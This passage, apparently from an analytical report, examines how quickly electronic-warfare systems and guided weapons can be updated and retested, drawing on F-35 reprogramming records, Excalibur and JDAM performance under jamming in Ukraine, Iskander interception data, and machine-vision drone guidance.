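The testing times seem to be for changes to the flight program, because elsewhere in the study the tests for a mission data change take hours. Without those testing times, the steps for a mission data change add up to roughly two weeks in the best case. On average, they add up to a little over seven months, plus the time it takes to collect the signal. The study's summary gives a longer best case of weeks or months for a single known threat. Urgent changes go faster partly because they are moved ahead of other work, and partly because analysts often already have the data from another region.

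### How fast an update has to be

Vedula and colleagues concluded that Air Force systems must be able to reprogram in seconds to minutes to react to the most advanced threats. In peacetime, an update that takes a year or more can be good enough for simple radars that change slowly. For important threats that can alter their signals, they wanted updates within weeks to months. In a crisis or a war, updates within hours or days would be enough against less capable opponents.

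The demand for responses within seconds comes from radars that use software to set their signals. Such a radar can produce a signal that nobody has recorded and switch rapidly between several signals. Some radars spread their energy so thinly that conventional receivers have trouble detecting them, and others send signals that look like commercial communications. A library built from past recordings could fail against such a radar in the middle of an engagement.

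This argument is plausible, but the figure is based on interviews, military doctrine and scenarios, and the published study does not measure how often enemy radars change. The need for fast updates also depends on the kind of change. An enemy radar can switch instantly to a setting that engineers prepared years ago, but devising a new setting takes much longer. If analysts have already recorded the prepared settings, a library can cover them without an update. Updates within seconds matter most for signals that an enemy has kept hidden or that the radar creates as it operates.

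The study also compares reprogramming with a more practical alternative, in which units share what they know about a new radar and coordinate an attack on it. This might take a few dozen minutes. Reprogramming should be faster than that to be worth having, especially since the alternative can fail at several points.

### What testers found at the F-35's laboratory

The F-35 needs far more data than older fighters because its mission data also control how its sensors search and how its software combines what they detect. These data are bundled into mission data loads, one for each region where the aircraft might fight and one for testing and training in the United States. The US Reprogramming Laboratory at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida creates and tests the loads.

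The 2017 edition of DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* traces the laboratory's problems back several years. The Pentagon identified a need for better equipment in 2012 and budgeted $45 million for it, but the F-35 programme office did not start the contracts. A study the office sponsored in 2014 concluded that each of the laboratory's two test lines needed 16 to 20 channels of signal generators, which feed simulated enemy radar pulses to the aircraft's sensors.

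In 2016 the laboratory practised an urgent change to the mission data, working normal business hours. The work took twice as many hours as the Air Force standard for a mature system. Teams supporting older aircraft routinely met that standard. The laboratory's staff lacked some of the necessary hardware and had no quick way to find ambiguities in the data, such as the overlap that a wider entry would create in the invented library.

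In the summer of 2017 the laboratory started work on mission data for Block 3F, the software version meant to give the F-35 its full planned combat capability. DOT&E expected the first fully verified load to take 12 to 15 months, with loads for other regions following about every three months. The detailed schedule was slower, with the first load due in July 2018 and the other four over the next 17 months.

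The 2017 forecast of 12 to 15 months was for building a complete load to work with new software, which had reached the laboratory late. Changing one entry in a finished load is a much smaller job. In a library of 200 entries, for example, new software could affect any of the 19,900 pairs that a receiver might confuse, while changing one entry could affect only the 199 pairs that include it. The work doesn't grow in exact proportion to the number of pairs, but the difference is large enough to make the 2017 figure a poor guide to how long an urgent fix would take.

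From September 2017, new aircraft arrived before the verified load was ready. They carried an earlier version of the Block 3F software and an early load that was only partly tested. DOT&E could not say how risky it would be to use these aircraft in combat.

DOT&E reported that better programming tools had arrived in 2018 and that by 2019 each test line had eight high-quality signal channels instead of three, though this was still no more than half the recommended number. In a second exercise, staff worked around the clock on an emergency change until they had produced a new load and uploaded it to the system that sends loads to squadrons. The exercise showed that the laboratory could complete such a change, but DOT&E did not publish how long it took, so the repair time cannot be compared with 2016.

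In 2020, DOT&E reported that the programme office had reduced or eliminated funding for flight tests of new mission data, leaving only laboratory tests that DOT&E considered inadequate. The programme was trying to deliver new aircraft software every six months, and the laboratory was not keeping pace. The laboratory also had to support several generations of aircraft hardware at once. The 2021 edition of DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* recommended that the programme finish working out what the laboratory needed for Block 4, the next series of upgrades.

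The laboratory could also be a target for cyberattack, since one corrupted file could affect every aircraft that loads it. Testers began a new round of cyber assessments there in fiscal 2024, according to that year's edition of DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*.

DOT&E's March 2026 account, *F-35 Lightning II*, does not mention mission data, but its findings on the aircraft's software are relevant because the data has to work with the software that reads it. No new combat capability reached the fleet in the year to September 2025. The latest software for aircraft with the older computers had gone through at least 13 versions, when three were planned, and was still unreleased more than 45 months after its first test flight. Another 158 aircraft had new computers, but none of those delivered to the US services was ready for combat.

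The laboratory had better tools by 2019 than in 2017, so it may well produce loads faster now. But DOT&E's latest account gives no current time for a full load or an urgent change, and the 2017 forecast is no substitute for current figures.

### How much of the delay is checking

The RAND estimates suggest that, once the intelligence is ready, testing takes up about half the time needed to change the flight program. Writing an F-35 update takes six months on average, and testing it takes another six. For the F-16, each step takes an average of 12 months. Much of this time is due to how the software is built, because a fix to a single function can require security checks, safety certification and tests of the entire aircraft system.

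Checking clearly accounts for part of the delay in producing mission data, but its share is harder to judge. Running the tests takes hours, but someone first has to build a simulation of the enemy radar, and Vedula and colleagues list that modelling among the slowest parts of the process. New files also wait for computers and test equipment. DOT&E's figure of 12 to 15 months covers creating, testing, optimising and verifying a load, with no separate figure for verification, so checking could take up a fifth of that time or half of it.

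Skipping the checks would get files to aircraft sooner, and the F-35 programme has partly done this by delivering aircraft with an unverified load and cutting flight tests. But repair time runs until a fix has been tested, and untested files leave squadrons to find errors the laboratory might have caught.

Errors in F-35 software are common. In fiscal 2025 testers wrote 17 deficiency reports on the latest software for the F-35's older computers, many of them about functions that had worked in earlier versions. DOT&E took this as a sign of inadequate integration and regression testing.

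Vedula and colleagues recommend dividing the software into separate packages so that a change to one function would not affect the rest. Some commercial companies already release code within hours of a programmer submitting it. Separate packages should reduce retesting but can't eliminate it, because one function may depend on the output of another. For example, if the receiver misidentifies a missile radar as a landing aid, the jammer may use the wrong response even though its own code hasn't changed.

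The value of faster tests also depends on how realistically they simulate the enemy. Eight signal channels were too few to reproduce several modern missile systems and the search radars that support them. A library entry may work well when one radar is transmitting but fail when the receiver has to separate that radar's pulses from many others. More signal generators would make the tests more realistic, but not necessarily faster.

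### Jammers that learn in flight

Vedula and colleagues doubt that automating the present steps one by one could cut the whole process to minutes. Speeding up one step moves the delay to the next, and automation would not supply missing data or remove outside regulations. They propose cognitive electronic warfare, in which machine-learning software on the aircraft learns about a threat, reprograms itself and counters the threat during the flight.

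One possible design works by trial and error. Suppose an aircraft with this software meets the missile radar at its new interval of 600 microseconds. No library entry matches, but a trained classifier estimates from the signal's behaviour that the radar is tracking the aircraft. The software tries noise jamming and monitors the radar's pulses. If they suggest that the radar is still tracking, the software sends back delayed copies of the pulses. If the radar then returns to searching, the software raises its estimate of how well delayed copies work against this kind of signal, and tries them sooner next time.

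The weak point is the feedback because the software, like the crews who fired Shrike missiles in Vietnam, can't reliably determine why a radar's signal changed. The radar may have stopped tracking for reasons unrelated to the jamming. A clever radar operator could even deliberately switch back to search mode whenever the jammer used a technique that did not work, which would train the software to favor that technique.

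Vedula and colleagues see a modified version of the present process as a key part of any cognitive system. They also call for more onboard computing power, better data, and software that is easier to update.

### Testing a system that changes itself

A system that learns in flight is no longer quite the version that testers approved. The formula for 59 successes in 59 trials assumes that every trial has the same chance of success. If the software learns between trials, the results come from 59 slightly different systems, and the version used in combat differs from all of them. That version may be better than the ones tested, but learning can also damage a skill that the system had before.

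Testing every new version separately soon becomes impossible. If 24 aircraft each fly ten missions and learn something different on each, the fleet produces 240 versions. Testing each version 59 times would take 14,160 trials, and the aircraft would have changed again before the trials were finished.

The simplest answer is to switch off learning during flight. Aircraft record unfamiliar signals, engineers retrain the software on the ground, and testers check the new version before anyone uses it. The test result then applies to the version in service. But this brings back much of the delay that cognitive electronic warfare is meant to remove, even if machine learning makes the new version quicker to produce.

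Testers could instead let the system learn but limit what it can do. Fixed software could block any response outside an approved set of frequencies, power levels and jamming techniques, and return control to the tested library if the learning software misbehaves. Testers could check those limits thoroughly in advance, which would support a claim that the system won't jam friendly radios, for example, but not a claim that it will defeat a new enemy radar.

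A more relevant test would measure the software's ability to learn. Testers could start each trial with the same version of the software and a simulated radar it has not encountered before, and count a success if it finds an effective response within 30 seconds. Because the software is reset every time, the trials again test the same system. Success in all of 59 trials would support a claim that this starting version can handle at least 95% of new radars like those in the test.

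An enemy does not pick his next radar at random from the testers' collection, though. A separate team could make the test harder by studying the software and designing radars to defeat it, but that team might still miss a design the enemy thinks of.

The result also applies only to the starting version of the software. It stays valid if crews reset the software after every flight, but the aircraft may then have to work out the same answer again the next day. If crews keep what the software has learned, they are flying an untested version.

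## Satellite-guided weapons and missile defence in Ukraine

The Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers by satellite. Its acceptance test and some of its combat results are public, so they can be compared directly. The shell passed its operational test, which included firing under jamming, in early 2014. By August 2023, only about 6% of the shells were hitting their targets, according to Ukrainian assessments that reached the press. The shell's performance did decline, but the two results measure different things, and the evidence doesn't support the most quoted claim about how fast it declined.

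### How jamming makes a satellite-guided weapon miss

Each satellite of the Global Positioning System (GPS) transmits the time and its own position. A receiver uses the signal's travel time to calculate its distance from the satellite. With signals from four satellites, it can calculate its position and correct its own clock. A timing error of one microsecond changes the calculated distance by 300 metres. A satellite-guided weapon also has an inertial system, which measures accelerations and turns and adds them up to estimate the weapon's position without any outside signal. Crews load the target's coordinates beforehand, and the weapon steers toward them, using GPS to correct the inertial estimate.

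GPS signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground. Thomas Withington's *Jamming JDAM*, a commentary published by the British defence institute RUSI, estimates that a Russian Zhitel jammer, with a reported output of 10 kilowatts, produces noise more than ten million times stronger than the satellite signal 30 kilometres away. A good receiver can block signals from the jammer's direction and still use satellites in other parts of the sky, but several jammers in different directions may leave it with fewer than the four satellites it needs.

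The weapon then has only its inertial estimate, which gets worse with time. Kyiv Post quotes the US Air Force's figures for the JDAM, a guidance kit for bombs. Half the bombs should land within 5 metres of the target with GPS, or within 30 metres without it, if the flight lasts no more than 100 seconds and the aircraft has supplied a good starting position. On a longer flight, the position error grows in proportion to time if it comes from an error in the starting speed, and with the square of time if it comes from a constant error in measured acceleration. A bomb that glides for 300 seconds could therefore miss by 90 metres because of a speed error, or by 270 metres because of an acceleration error.

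False satellite signals cause a different kind of miss by making the weapon miscalculate its position. If an enemy transmitter overpowers the real signals and makes the calculated position 200 metres east of the true one, the weapon steers west to correct the apparent error and lands 200 metres west of the target. Encryption makes it hard to forge a military GPS signal, but an enemy can receive the real signals and rebroadcast them at higher power, much as a jammer returns delayed copies of radar pulses. An electronic warfare specialist told Withington that this might deceive a JDAM. Kyiv Post reported that it was unclear which method Russia had used.

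### The Excalibur shell on the range and in Ukraine

According to DOT&E's *Excalibur Increment 1b M982E1*, the US Army tested the newest version of the Excalibur shell, Ib, at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona in January and February 2014. It was 97% reliable, against a requirement of 90%. The median miss was 2.0 metres for all shells, and 3.7 metres for those fired without jamming at targets 32 kilometres away. The shell met the Army's accuracy requirement of 10 metres with and without GPS jamming. Full production began that June with an order for 757 shells.

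Ukraine was reportedly using Excalibur shells by September 2022, when Euromaidan Press (2022) described American plans to replace those sent there. The best-known combat figures come from confidential Ukrainian reports, which The Washington Post revealed in May 2024. The New York Times saw one report and was told about another. According to Kyiv Post's summary of the Times account, researchers collected data on nearly 3,000 shells fired on three fronts between December 2022 and August 2023, and the hit rate fell from 55% in January to 6% in August.

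DOT&E's accuracy figures are a better comparison for these hit rates than reliability, which normally counts only whether a shell works as designed. A hit also requires correct coordinates and a target that stays where it is. If the misses followed the usual bell-shaped pattern, a median miss of 3.7 metres would put more than 99% of working shells within 10 metres. Allowing for the 3% that failed, about 96 shells in 100 would have landed that close.

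Even before the decline, the hit rate in combat was well below the roughly 96% achieved in testing. Watling and Sylvia (2025), in *Competitive Electronic Warfare in Modern Land Operations*, put it at 70% when Ukraine first used the shell, and attribute most of the early misses to wrong coordinates from the people calling for fire. They put it at 6% in August 2023, and blame Russian electronic warfare for the fall. The enemy therefore caused at most the drop from 55% or 70% to 6%, while the earlier drop from about 96% reflects the difference between test and combat conditions.

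The 6% figure is uncertain. The Ukrainian assessors relied on direct visual observation, and they warned that crews had fired far fewer shells later in the period and that many of these had gone unobserved. Suppose crews fired 100 shells in a month, observers saw 50 of them land, and three of those hit. The observed hit rate would be 6%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 53%, depending on how many of the unobserved shells hit. The upper end is very unlikely. Observation probably wasn't random, because jamming can also interfere with the drones that watch for hits. The unobserved shells may therefore have flown through the heaviest jamming and hit even less often.

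The reported costs don't quite fit the hit rates either. Kyiv Post puts the cost per successful strike at $300,000 in January and $1.9 million in August, just over six times as much. At a constant price per shell, a fall in the hit rate from 55% to 6% would have raised the cost about ninefold. The cost figures imply a hit rate of nearly 9% in August, which still agrees with The Washington Post's "less than 10%".

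GPS jamming may not explain the whole decline. Guided shells from other countries also became less effective, including some that didn't use GPS, and The Washington Post could not establish why. Kyiv Post suggests that Russian jamming may have affected the drones that located the targets, leading crews to load the wrong coordinates. It adds that Excalibur needs time-consuming calculations before firing, which crews may have skipped. Neither newspaper says how close a shell had to land to count as a hit.

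Still, other evidence supports a large drop. *The latest in the battle of jamming with electronic beams* (2023), an article in The Economist, reported that Excalibur shells began to fail in March 2023 and that weeks went by without a hit. Ukrainian gunners stopped using the shell, and the United States stopped supplying it. The drop would still be large if the August figure were off by a few percentage points.

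### Whether the 2014 result went out of date

If the 2014 result applied to the shells in Ukraine, it seems to have stayed valid for about nine years, though for most of that time the shell faced no opponent with Russia's ability to jam GPS. Adaptation took much less time. Counting from September 2022, when the shell was already in use, failures became obvious after about six months and the hit rate fell to 6% after eleven months.

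The result may not have applied in Ukraine, either because Russia adapted after 2014 or because the test never covered the jamming that Russia could already produce. The combat record would look the same in both cases, and DOT&E's summary does not give the power, number or position of the jammers at Yuma. Those details matter because a shell that resists one weak jammer could fail against several strong ones around its target.

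It is also unclear whether the shells that failed in Ukraine were the version DOT&E tested. DOT&E tested the Ib, designated M982E1, while the budget document that Euromaidan Press quotes refers only to replacing the "M982 Excalibur" munitions sent to Ukraine. That could mean the older Ia versions or the whole family. If Ukraine mostly received older shells, their failure is still evidence about GPS-guided weapons, but it does not contradict the Ib's test result.

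### Where "six weeks" came from

In a popular version of the Excalibur story, the shell's effectiveness fell from 70% to 6% in six weeks. The claim goes back at least to Patt (2024), *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt*, written testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. Patt, a fellow at the Hudson Institute think tank in Washington, credited this and other examples from Ukraine to Jack Watling of RUSI.

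At the hearing on 13 March 2024, Patt said the fall had taken "a matter of a few months", according to the transcript in the House Armed Services Committee's *Too Critical to Fail* (2024). Defense One (2024) reported this spoken version. Watling and Sylvia's own paper, published in January 2025, gives the same figures, 70% and 6%, but does not mention six weeks.

The six-week figure should therefore be dropped. It also doesn't fit the dates well, since crews were using the shell by September 2022 and the 6% figure is from August 2023. A steep decline could have happened within six weeks on one front in the spring of 2023, which might be how the figure arose, but no published data show it. Patt has also given two different figures for how long a Ukrainian radio lasts before it needs reprogramming, three months in writing and three weeks in speech. These figures illustrate a real problem but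 are too imprecise to use for setting a retest date.

### A full cycle in six months

The JDAM shows the contest more clearly because its makers produced a fix. The kit adds GPS guidance and movable fins to an unguided bomb. Ukraine received an extended-range version that can glide up to 80 kilometres, so aircraft can drop it while staying away from Russian short-range air defences.

According to the Washington Post's account of the Ukrainian assessments, the bombs arrived in February 2023 and surprised the Russians. Within weeks their success rate fell because the guidance could not resist jamming, and bombs missed by 20 metres to about 1.2 kilometres. The United States and the manufacturers delivered improved guidance systems in May. Russia stepped up its countermeasures over the summer, and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July, though it was above 60% for much of the year.

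Inertial guidance accurate to 30 metres does not explain the largest misses. Long glides or false signals could account for some of the difference. Ukraine's Soviet-built aircraft may also have given the bombs a poorer start than American aircraft would. Kyiv Post questions whether those aircraft could pass on the encrypted GPS information that the kit normally receives. Testing the same kit on an American F-16 would not have revealed such a problem.

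Adaptation took weeks. Withington mentions that a Ukrainian air force spokesperson was still praising the bombs' accuracy in March, and that leaked American documents showed concern about jamming in April. If someone identified the problem between late February and April, the repair took between a few weeks and three months. The second Russian response took about two months. A successful retest in May would have been a poor guide by July, and anyone who looked only at full-year results could have missed the summer slump.

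The published account doesn't include the July hit rate or the reason it later improved. The May repair may have kept the July rate from falling even lower, or Russia may have moved its jammers elsewhere afterwards. A bomb that hits 60% of the time may still be worth dropping, just as the SA-2 remained useful at a lower hit rate.

### A bomb that held up, and the fixes for others

The GBU-39 small-diameter bomb, a lighter satellite-guided weapon, did much better. Ukraine first received it in November 2023, and the assessments found that nearly 90% of the bombs dropped from aircraft hit their targets. The assessments run only to April 2024, so this hit rate covers about five months of use at most, and Excalibur was also still performing well after its first five months.

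The Ukrainian explanation for the air-dropped bomb's success is that its small surface makes it harder for Russian systems to detect and intercept. That could explain why few were shot down, but a small surface does not make a GPS receiver harder to jam. The ground-launched version, which a rocket carries into the air, performed poorly. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said that an adapted weapon, which experts identified as this one, had failed for several reasons, including jamming, tactics and logistics. The bomb's resistance to jamming therefore can't fully explain the air-dropped version's success. Launch conditions and flight path must matter too, and a test result for one version does not apply to the other.

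Much of the response to jamming was to work around it. Ukrainian forces used drones to attack known jammers before firing rockets from HIMARS, an American truck-mounted launcher. The Americans were adding equipment to the launchers to determine their location accurately. Ukraine also asked for older unguided rockets that scatter small bombs over a wide area, because these rockets have no satellite receiver to jam. Britain's Storm Shadow cruise missile is less vulnerable to jamming because it can compare the ground below with a stored map.

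How much a fix for jamming needs to improve accuracy depends on the target. One Ukrainian official complained that HIMARS had become completely ineffective, while Kyiv still considered its rockets effective overall. Both views can make sense, because a rocket that lands 10 metres off may still destroy part of an ammunition depot but would miss a pontoon bridge and land in the water.

Other repairs were still only planned in May 2024. The Americans were adjusting the ground-launched bomb before sending it again, and Kyiv Post reported that they intended to supply JDAMs with a seeker that homes in on the jammer. Ukrainian officials said they had reported Excalibur's failures and received no answer. An American official countered that the Pentagon and manufacturers sometimes delivered solutions within hours or days, but gave no examples. Neither newspaper gives hit rates for the repaired weapons,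 so their accounts don't show how well the fixes worked or whether they still worked in 2025 and 2026.

### Iskander missiles and the problem of a few good nights

In the autumn of 2025, press reports claimed that Ukraine had become much worse at stopping Russia's Iskander-M ballistic missile. Several suggested that Russia had changed the missile's software so it could dodge the American Patriot system near the end of its flight. In this case, the defence is the system whose performance is in question, and the change to the attacking missile is the countermeasure.

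RUSI's *Iskander* (2025), by Sam Cranny-Evans and Sidharth Kaushal, examines the claim using strike data compiled by the Ukrainian researcher Petro Ivaniuk. It finds that interceptions are clustered, with Ukraine stopping no ballistic missiles in most attacks and most or all of them in a few. The table gives the paper's totals for Iskanders and the similar North Korean KN-23, with and without a few unusually successful engagements. The October figures are for Iskanders only.

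| Period in 2025 | Missiles fired | Intercepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the year to summer | 128 | 20 | 16% |
| June–September | 179 | 67 | 37% |
| June–September, without two engagements | 144 | 42 | 29% |
| 1–24 October | 78 | 14 | 18% |
| 1–24 October, without 22 October | 67 | 8 | 12% |

In the two summer engagements, Ukraine intercepted eight out of eight missiles and 17 out of 27. They were among six engagements that produced 52 of the summer's 67 interceptions. Cranny-Evans and Kaushal don't give the total number of missiles in those six, but if it was between 62 (the lowest possible figure) and 100, Ukraine stopped between 13% and 19% of the missiles in the summer's other engagements, which is close to the rate earlier in the year. Much of the apparent fall in October may therefore have been a return to the usual rate after a few very successful engagements.

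An improved Iskander might still have reduced the average by making such good engagements rarer, but the data contain too few of them to tell. Missiles in one attack face the same battery, crew and stock of interceptors, so their outcomes are linked. There were only 50 attacks that summer, and 36 of them produced no interceptions. If the 179 summer missiles were independent trials, as in the formula for 59 successes, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points either way. Because they aren't, it is probably wider.

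The interception rate also depends on where Russia aims. Ukraine had only six Patriot batteries, and a missile that hits an undefended town does not show that Patriot failed. If Patriot stops 40% of the missiles aimed at places it protects and none of the others, the national rate is 20% when half of all missiles go to protected places and 8% when only a fifth do, even if the missiles and interceptors are the same. Russia did put more emphasis on training sites near the front in 2025. But Cranny-Evans and Kaushal still found a decline from about 2024 when they looked only at places known to have a Patriot launcher.

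They consider two technical explanations plausible. Russia may be firing the Iskander on a steeper path, so that it comes down faster. This would let it turn harder, because doubling the speed quadruples the available turning force. But the most modern Patriot interceptor has hit faster targets in tests, so this should matter more for the older type that Ukraine also uses. Alternatively, Russia may have improved the Iskander's decoys. That would fit the reports of a software change, but there is no direct evidence that the decoys have improved.

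Larger attacks are a less convincing explanation, although they did become more common. Russia launched 42 attacks with more than 300 drones and missiles in 2025, after only three with more than 200 in 2024, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, January 13, 2026* (2026). If these attacks were overwhelming the defences, interception rates should be lowest when many Iskanders arrive together. Cranny-Evans and Kaushal found signs that the rates were higher in those cases.

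A shortage of interceptors would also lower the interception rate, even if the Iskander had not changed. Kyiv Post's *Russian Missile Bombardment Exploits Ukraine Air Defense Ammo Shortages* reports that Ukrainian air defence units were short of ammunition in January 2026. By Kyiv Post's count from air force records, Russia fired 54 ballistic missiles that month and Ukraine stopped 21, or 39%, which is as good as the previous summer's rate. But OSINTukraine's *Russia fired a record 91 ballistic missiles at Ukraine in January* (2026), a less reliable source, reports that the Ukrainian analyst Oleksandr Kovalenko counted 91 launches that month, including 56 in the first two weeks. If Russia fired 91 and Ukraine stopped 21, the rate was 23%, only a little better than in October.

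## Drones with machine-vision guidance in Ukraine

Satellite-guided shells and bombs missed their targets in Ukraine because they depended on radio signals that Russia could jam. Small attack drones have the same weakness. Most are first-person-view (FPV) drones, whose pilots watch the drone's camera feed through goggles and steer by radio until the drone hits something and explodes. Some now carry software that can fly the last stretch without the pilot. That software often includes a trained model, so these drones are the closest case to a learned component being used in combat against an enemy trying to defeat it.

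### Why pilots lose control near the target

As a drone approaches a jammer near its target, the jammer's noise gets stronger while the signal from the distant pilot gets weaker. Control therefore tends to fail in the final seconds. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report by Kateryna Bondar of the Washington think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews, describes portable Russian jammers that cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment. A drone flying at 20 metres a second would cross 250 metres in about 12 seconds, with nobody steering it during that time.

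Hills and buildings can also block the signal. Even a working link may lag by two to three seconds, during which a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres.

Jamming brings down at least half of FPV drones before they reach the target, according to Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025), which summarizes a report in that magazine. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) reports that pilots' complaints about falling success rates led Nazar Bigun, a software engineer whose volunteers were building FPV drones, to look for a remedy. In 2024 he co-founded NORDA Dynamics, which makes a guidance module that other manufacturers can attach to their drones.

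### What happens after the pilot picks a target

With NORDA's module, the pilot flies the drone until the target is in view and places a cursor over it. A small window shows a steadied close-up. The pilot then approves the attack, and the module flies the drone the rest of the way, even if the radio link fails. Early modules could cover the last 400 metres, which was enough to take over outside a 300-metre jamming zone. The fifth version, in the summer of 2025, could cover 2,000 metres.

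A drone can keep a chosen target in view without a trained model. A simple tracker stores the part of the image the pilot selected and searches each new frame for the closest match. Another program turns the drone toward that match. Manufacturers add trained models at different stages. A module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, which costs $50 to $100, uses one algorithm to follow the target, another to control the flight, and a neural network to keep correcting the target's outline. The company ZIR System uses a pretrained model earlier, to detect soldiers, trucks, tanks and other targets in the camera image.

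Some newer drones leave more of the targeting to software. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) describes the Hornet, which can identify and track targets by itself after a crew launches it toward an area. Its developers trained it on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment. But *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026), published in a Norwegian engineering magazine in June, reports that pilots still fly most drones by hand until the last stretch of the flight.

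The trained and untrained parts can fail in different ways. A recognition model may miss a tank that looks unlike the tanks in its training data. A tracker compares the target with how it looked a moment ago, so it doesn't need to recognise tanks, but it can switch to a nearby object that looks similar. Combat footage from January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet-3 drone locking onto an armoured vehicle and then swerving into a pile of debris, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). The footage can't show which part of the software failed.

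Cheap cameras make both jobs harder. If a camera spreads a 120-degree view evenly across 720 pixels, each degree gets six pixels, so a vehicle 6 metres long spans about 20 pixels at 100 metres but only four at 500. One Ukrainian developer told reporters in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. NORDA's figure of 2,000 metres therefore applies to its own module, which may have a better camera or may need only to track a target the pilot has already picked out.

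### What the claimed hit rates measure

In the most quoted comparison, from Bondar's CSIS study, autonomous guidance raises the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. A Ukrainian official gave Reuters different figures in July 2024, in a report carried by The Christian Science Monitor. Manufacturers make their own claims, including one for the Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. DroneXL (2026) traces that claim to a sales pamphlet.

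| Source | Without the guidance | With it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, general comparison | 10–20% | 70–80% | estimates that several interviewees agreed on |
| CSIS, front-line operators | 10–15% typically, 30–50% for skilled pilots | not given | interviews |
| Official quoted by Reuters | 30–50% for most units, as low as 10% for new pilots | about 80% | the 80% is a prediction |
| Developers, in Euromaidan Press | not given | 80% | manufacturers' claim |
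| Bumblebee pamphlet, in DroneXL | not given | over 70% | manufacturer's claim |

None of these rates is reported with the number of attacks it is based on. The Bumblebee pamphlet also mentions more than 1,000 combat flights by the spring of 2025, but it is unclear which flights the rate covers, so multiplying the two figures to get 700 hits would be wrong. CSIS is the most independent of these sources and interviewed people from several military organisations and companies, but they may have been repeating a figure that was common in the field.

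The size of the improvement also depends on the pilot. CSIS calls it three- to fourfold, which fits a starting hit rate of about 20%. A pilot who goes from 10% to 70% improves sevenfold, while one who already hits 30% to 50% of the time would improve by a factor of 1.4 to 2.7. Much of the benefit may come from letting beginners do what good pilots already could.

What counts as a hit can also vary. Operators told Bondar that guided drones strike within a "reasonable" radius, so they will probably hit a tank but not necessarily its weak point. A skilled pilot who aims for the engine and misses by a metre might report a failure that the software's developer would count as a success.

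Another difficulty is deciding which flights to count. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones and loses 50 before the pilots have a target in view. The other 50 lock on, and 40 hit. The guidance worked in 80% of the flights that used it, but only 40% of the drones launched hit their targets.

That might explain why people at the front have been less enthusiastic than the developers. The commander of Typhoon, a Ukrainian drone unit, told Forbes that results were mixed. A manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years called it "raw" in May 2025, according to the Institute for the Study of War. He said it normally worked on fixed-wing drones, but quadcopters struggled to get within range of a target and to follow moving ones. Technicians told The New York Times later in 2025 that AI-enhanced weapons tended to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control.

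NORDA's demonstration was easier than combat. For half an hour, a drone chased a car that kept turning. On each approach, the drone closed in until the pilot pulled it away. The car was slow and alone, in daylight, with no trees or power lines in the way.

Use of the guidance has still grown quickly. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the nearly two million it built that year. By the end of 2025 NORDA alone had supplied more than 50,000 modules. Trench Art, a military newsletter, describes AI guidance as widespread and the jamming problem as largely solved, which is a stronger claim than the published numbers can support. According to JL (2026), a repost of a New York Times report, interceptor drones made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Russia's long-range Shahed-type drones between November and June, but a count of strikes doesn't show how many attempts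 failed.

The official totals have the same problem. Ukraine's defence ministry counted 105,800 successful drone strikes in January 2026 and 200,218 in June (Hodunova, 2026, *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026*). Drone contracts in the first half of the year were worth twice as much as in the same period of 2025, so units may simply have flown more drones.

### Defeating the model or the drone

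Russian soldiers have many ways to stop a vision-guided drone, but most of them have little to do with vision. One test is whether a countermeasure would work equally well against a human pilot with a perfect radio link. For example, both sides hang mesh from poles and fit netting, grates or welded cages to vehicles, and these catch a drone whether a person or a model is steering it. Retraining the model would not help, but a hit rate measured against bare vehicles would no longer apply.

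Jamming can also stop a drone before its vision software is in use. The software takes over only once the pilot has found a target, so it cannot help a drone that loses its link earlier. The head of a Ukrainian drone company said in the summer of 2024 that Russia was placing jammers along the front line instead of near the targets, which made it hard to stay connected after launch. The VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system, partly addresses this problem. It can hold the drone's height, speed and direction through a jammed area, and the pilot takes over again on the other side.

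Russia has begun fitting its Supercam drones with detectors that sense an approaching interceptor and trigger evasive turns, according to The Strategist's *Ever-faster weapon cycles* (2025). A sharp turn could take the Supercam out of a machine-vision tracker's view, but a human pilot would also have trouble following it.

Concealment and decoys are closer to attacks on the model. CSIS reports that both armies use camouflage, inflatable tanks and false artillery positions, which confuse recognition software as well as people. CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* describes some Russian soldiers advancing alone under thermal blankets. A blanket can hide a soldier from a thermal camera whether a person or a program examines the image, so its use is not evidence that Russia is adapting to AI. The same is true of smoke, which blocks an ordinary camera's view in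 either case.

When a pilot chooses the target, a decoy only has to fool the pilot. If the pilot selects an inflatable tank, the tracker will steer to it correctly, and the attack may even be recorded as a hit. The Hornet's model makes more of the targeting choice itself, so the decoy has to fool the model. Russia therefore has more reason to study the model's mistakes as Ukraine hands more of the choice to software.

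Russian specialists have already taken apart a damaged Bumblebee drone and reported that its electronics were of very high quality. Ukrainian developers encrypt their software because an enemy can copy the hardware within weeks. Encryption makes the machine-vision model harder to extract, but it doesn't stop an enemy from watching which targets the drones miss.

CSIS says that AI can help identify decoys and camouflaged targets, and that engineers must keep retraining their models as the enemy's methods change. The retraining suggests that developers expect performance to decline, but the size of the decline is unknown. Neither CSIS nor the Institute for the Study of War gives hit rates for one version of a vision model at successive dates, and the strike counts from 2026 don't provide them either. There is no record for these drones comparable to the month-by-month decline reported for Excalibur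 or the decay that researchers have measured in civilian classifiers.

Frequent updates would make such a decline hard to observe. NORDA was founded in 2024 and reached the fifth version of its product by the summer of 2025, an average of no more than about four months per version. If the enemy found a weakness in the third version after five months, most units might already have replaced it. The overall hit rate could then stay level even as each version's hit rate fell.

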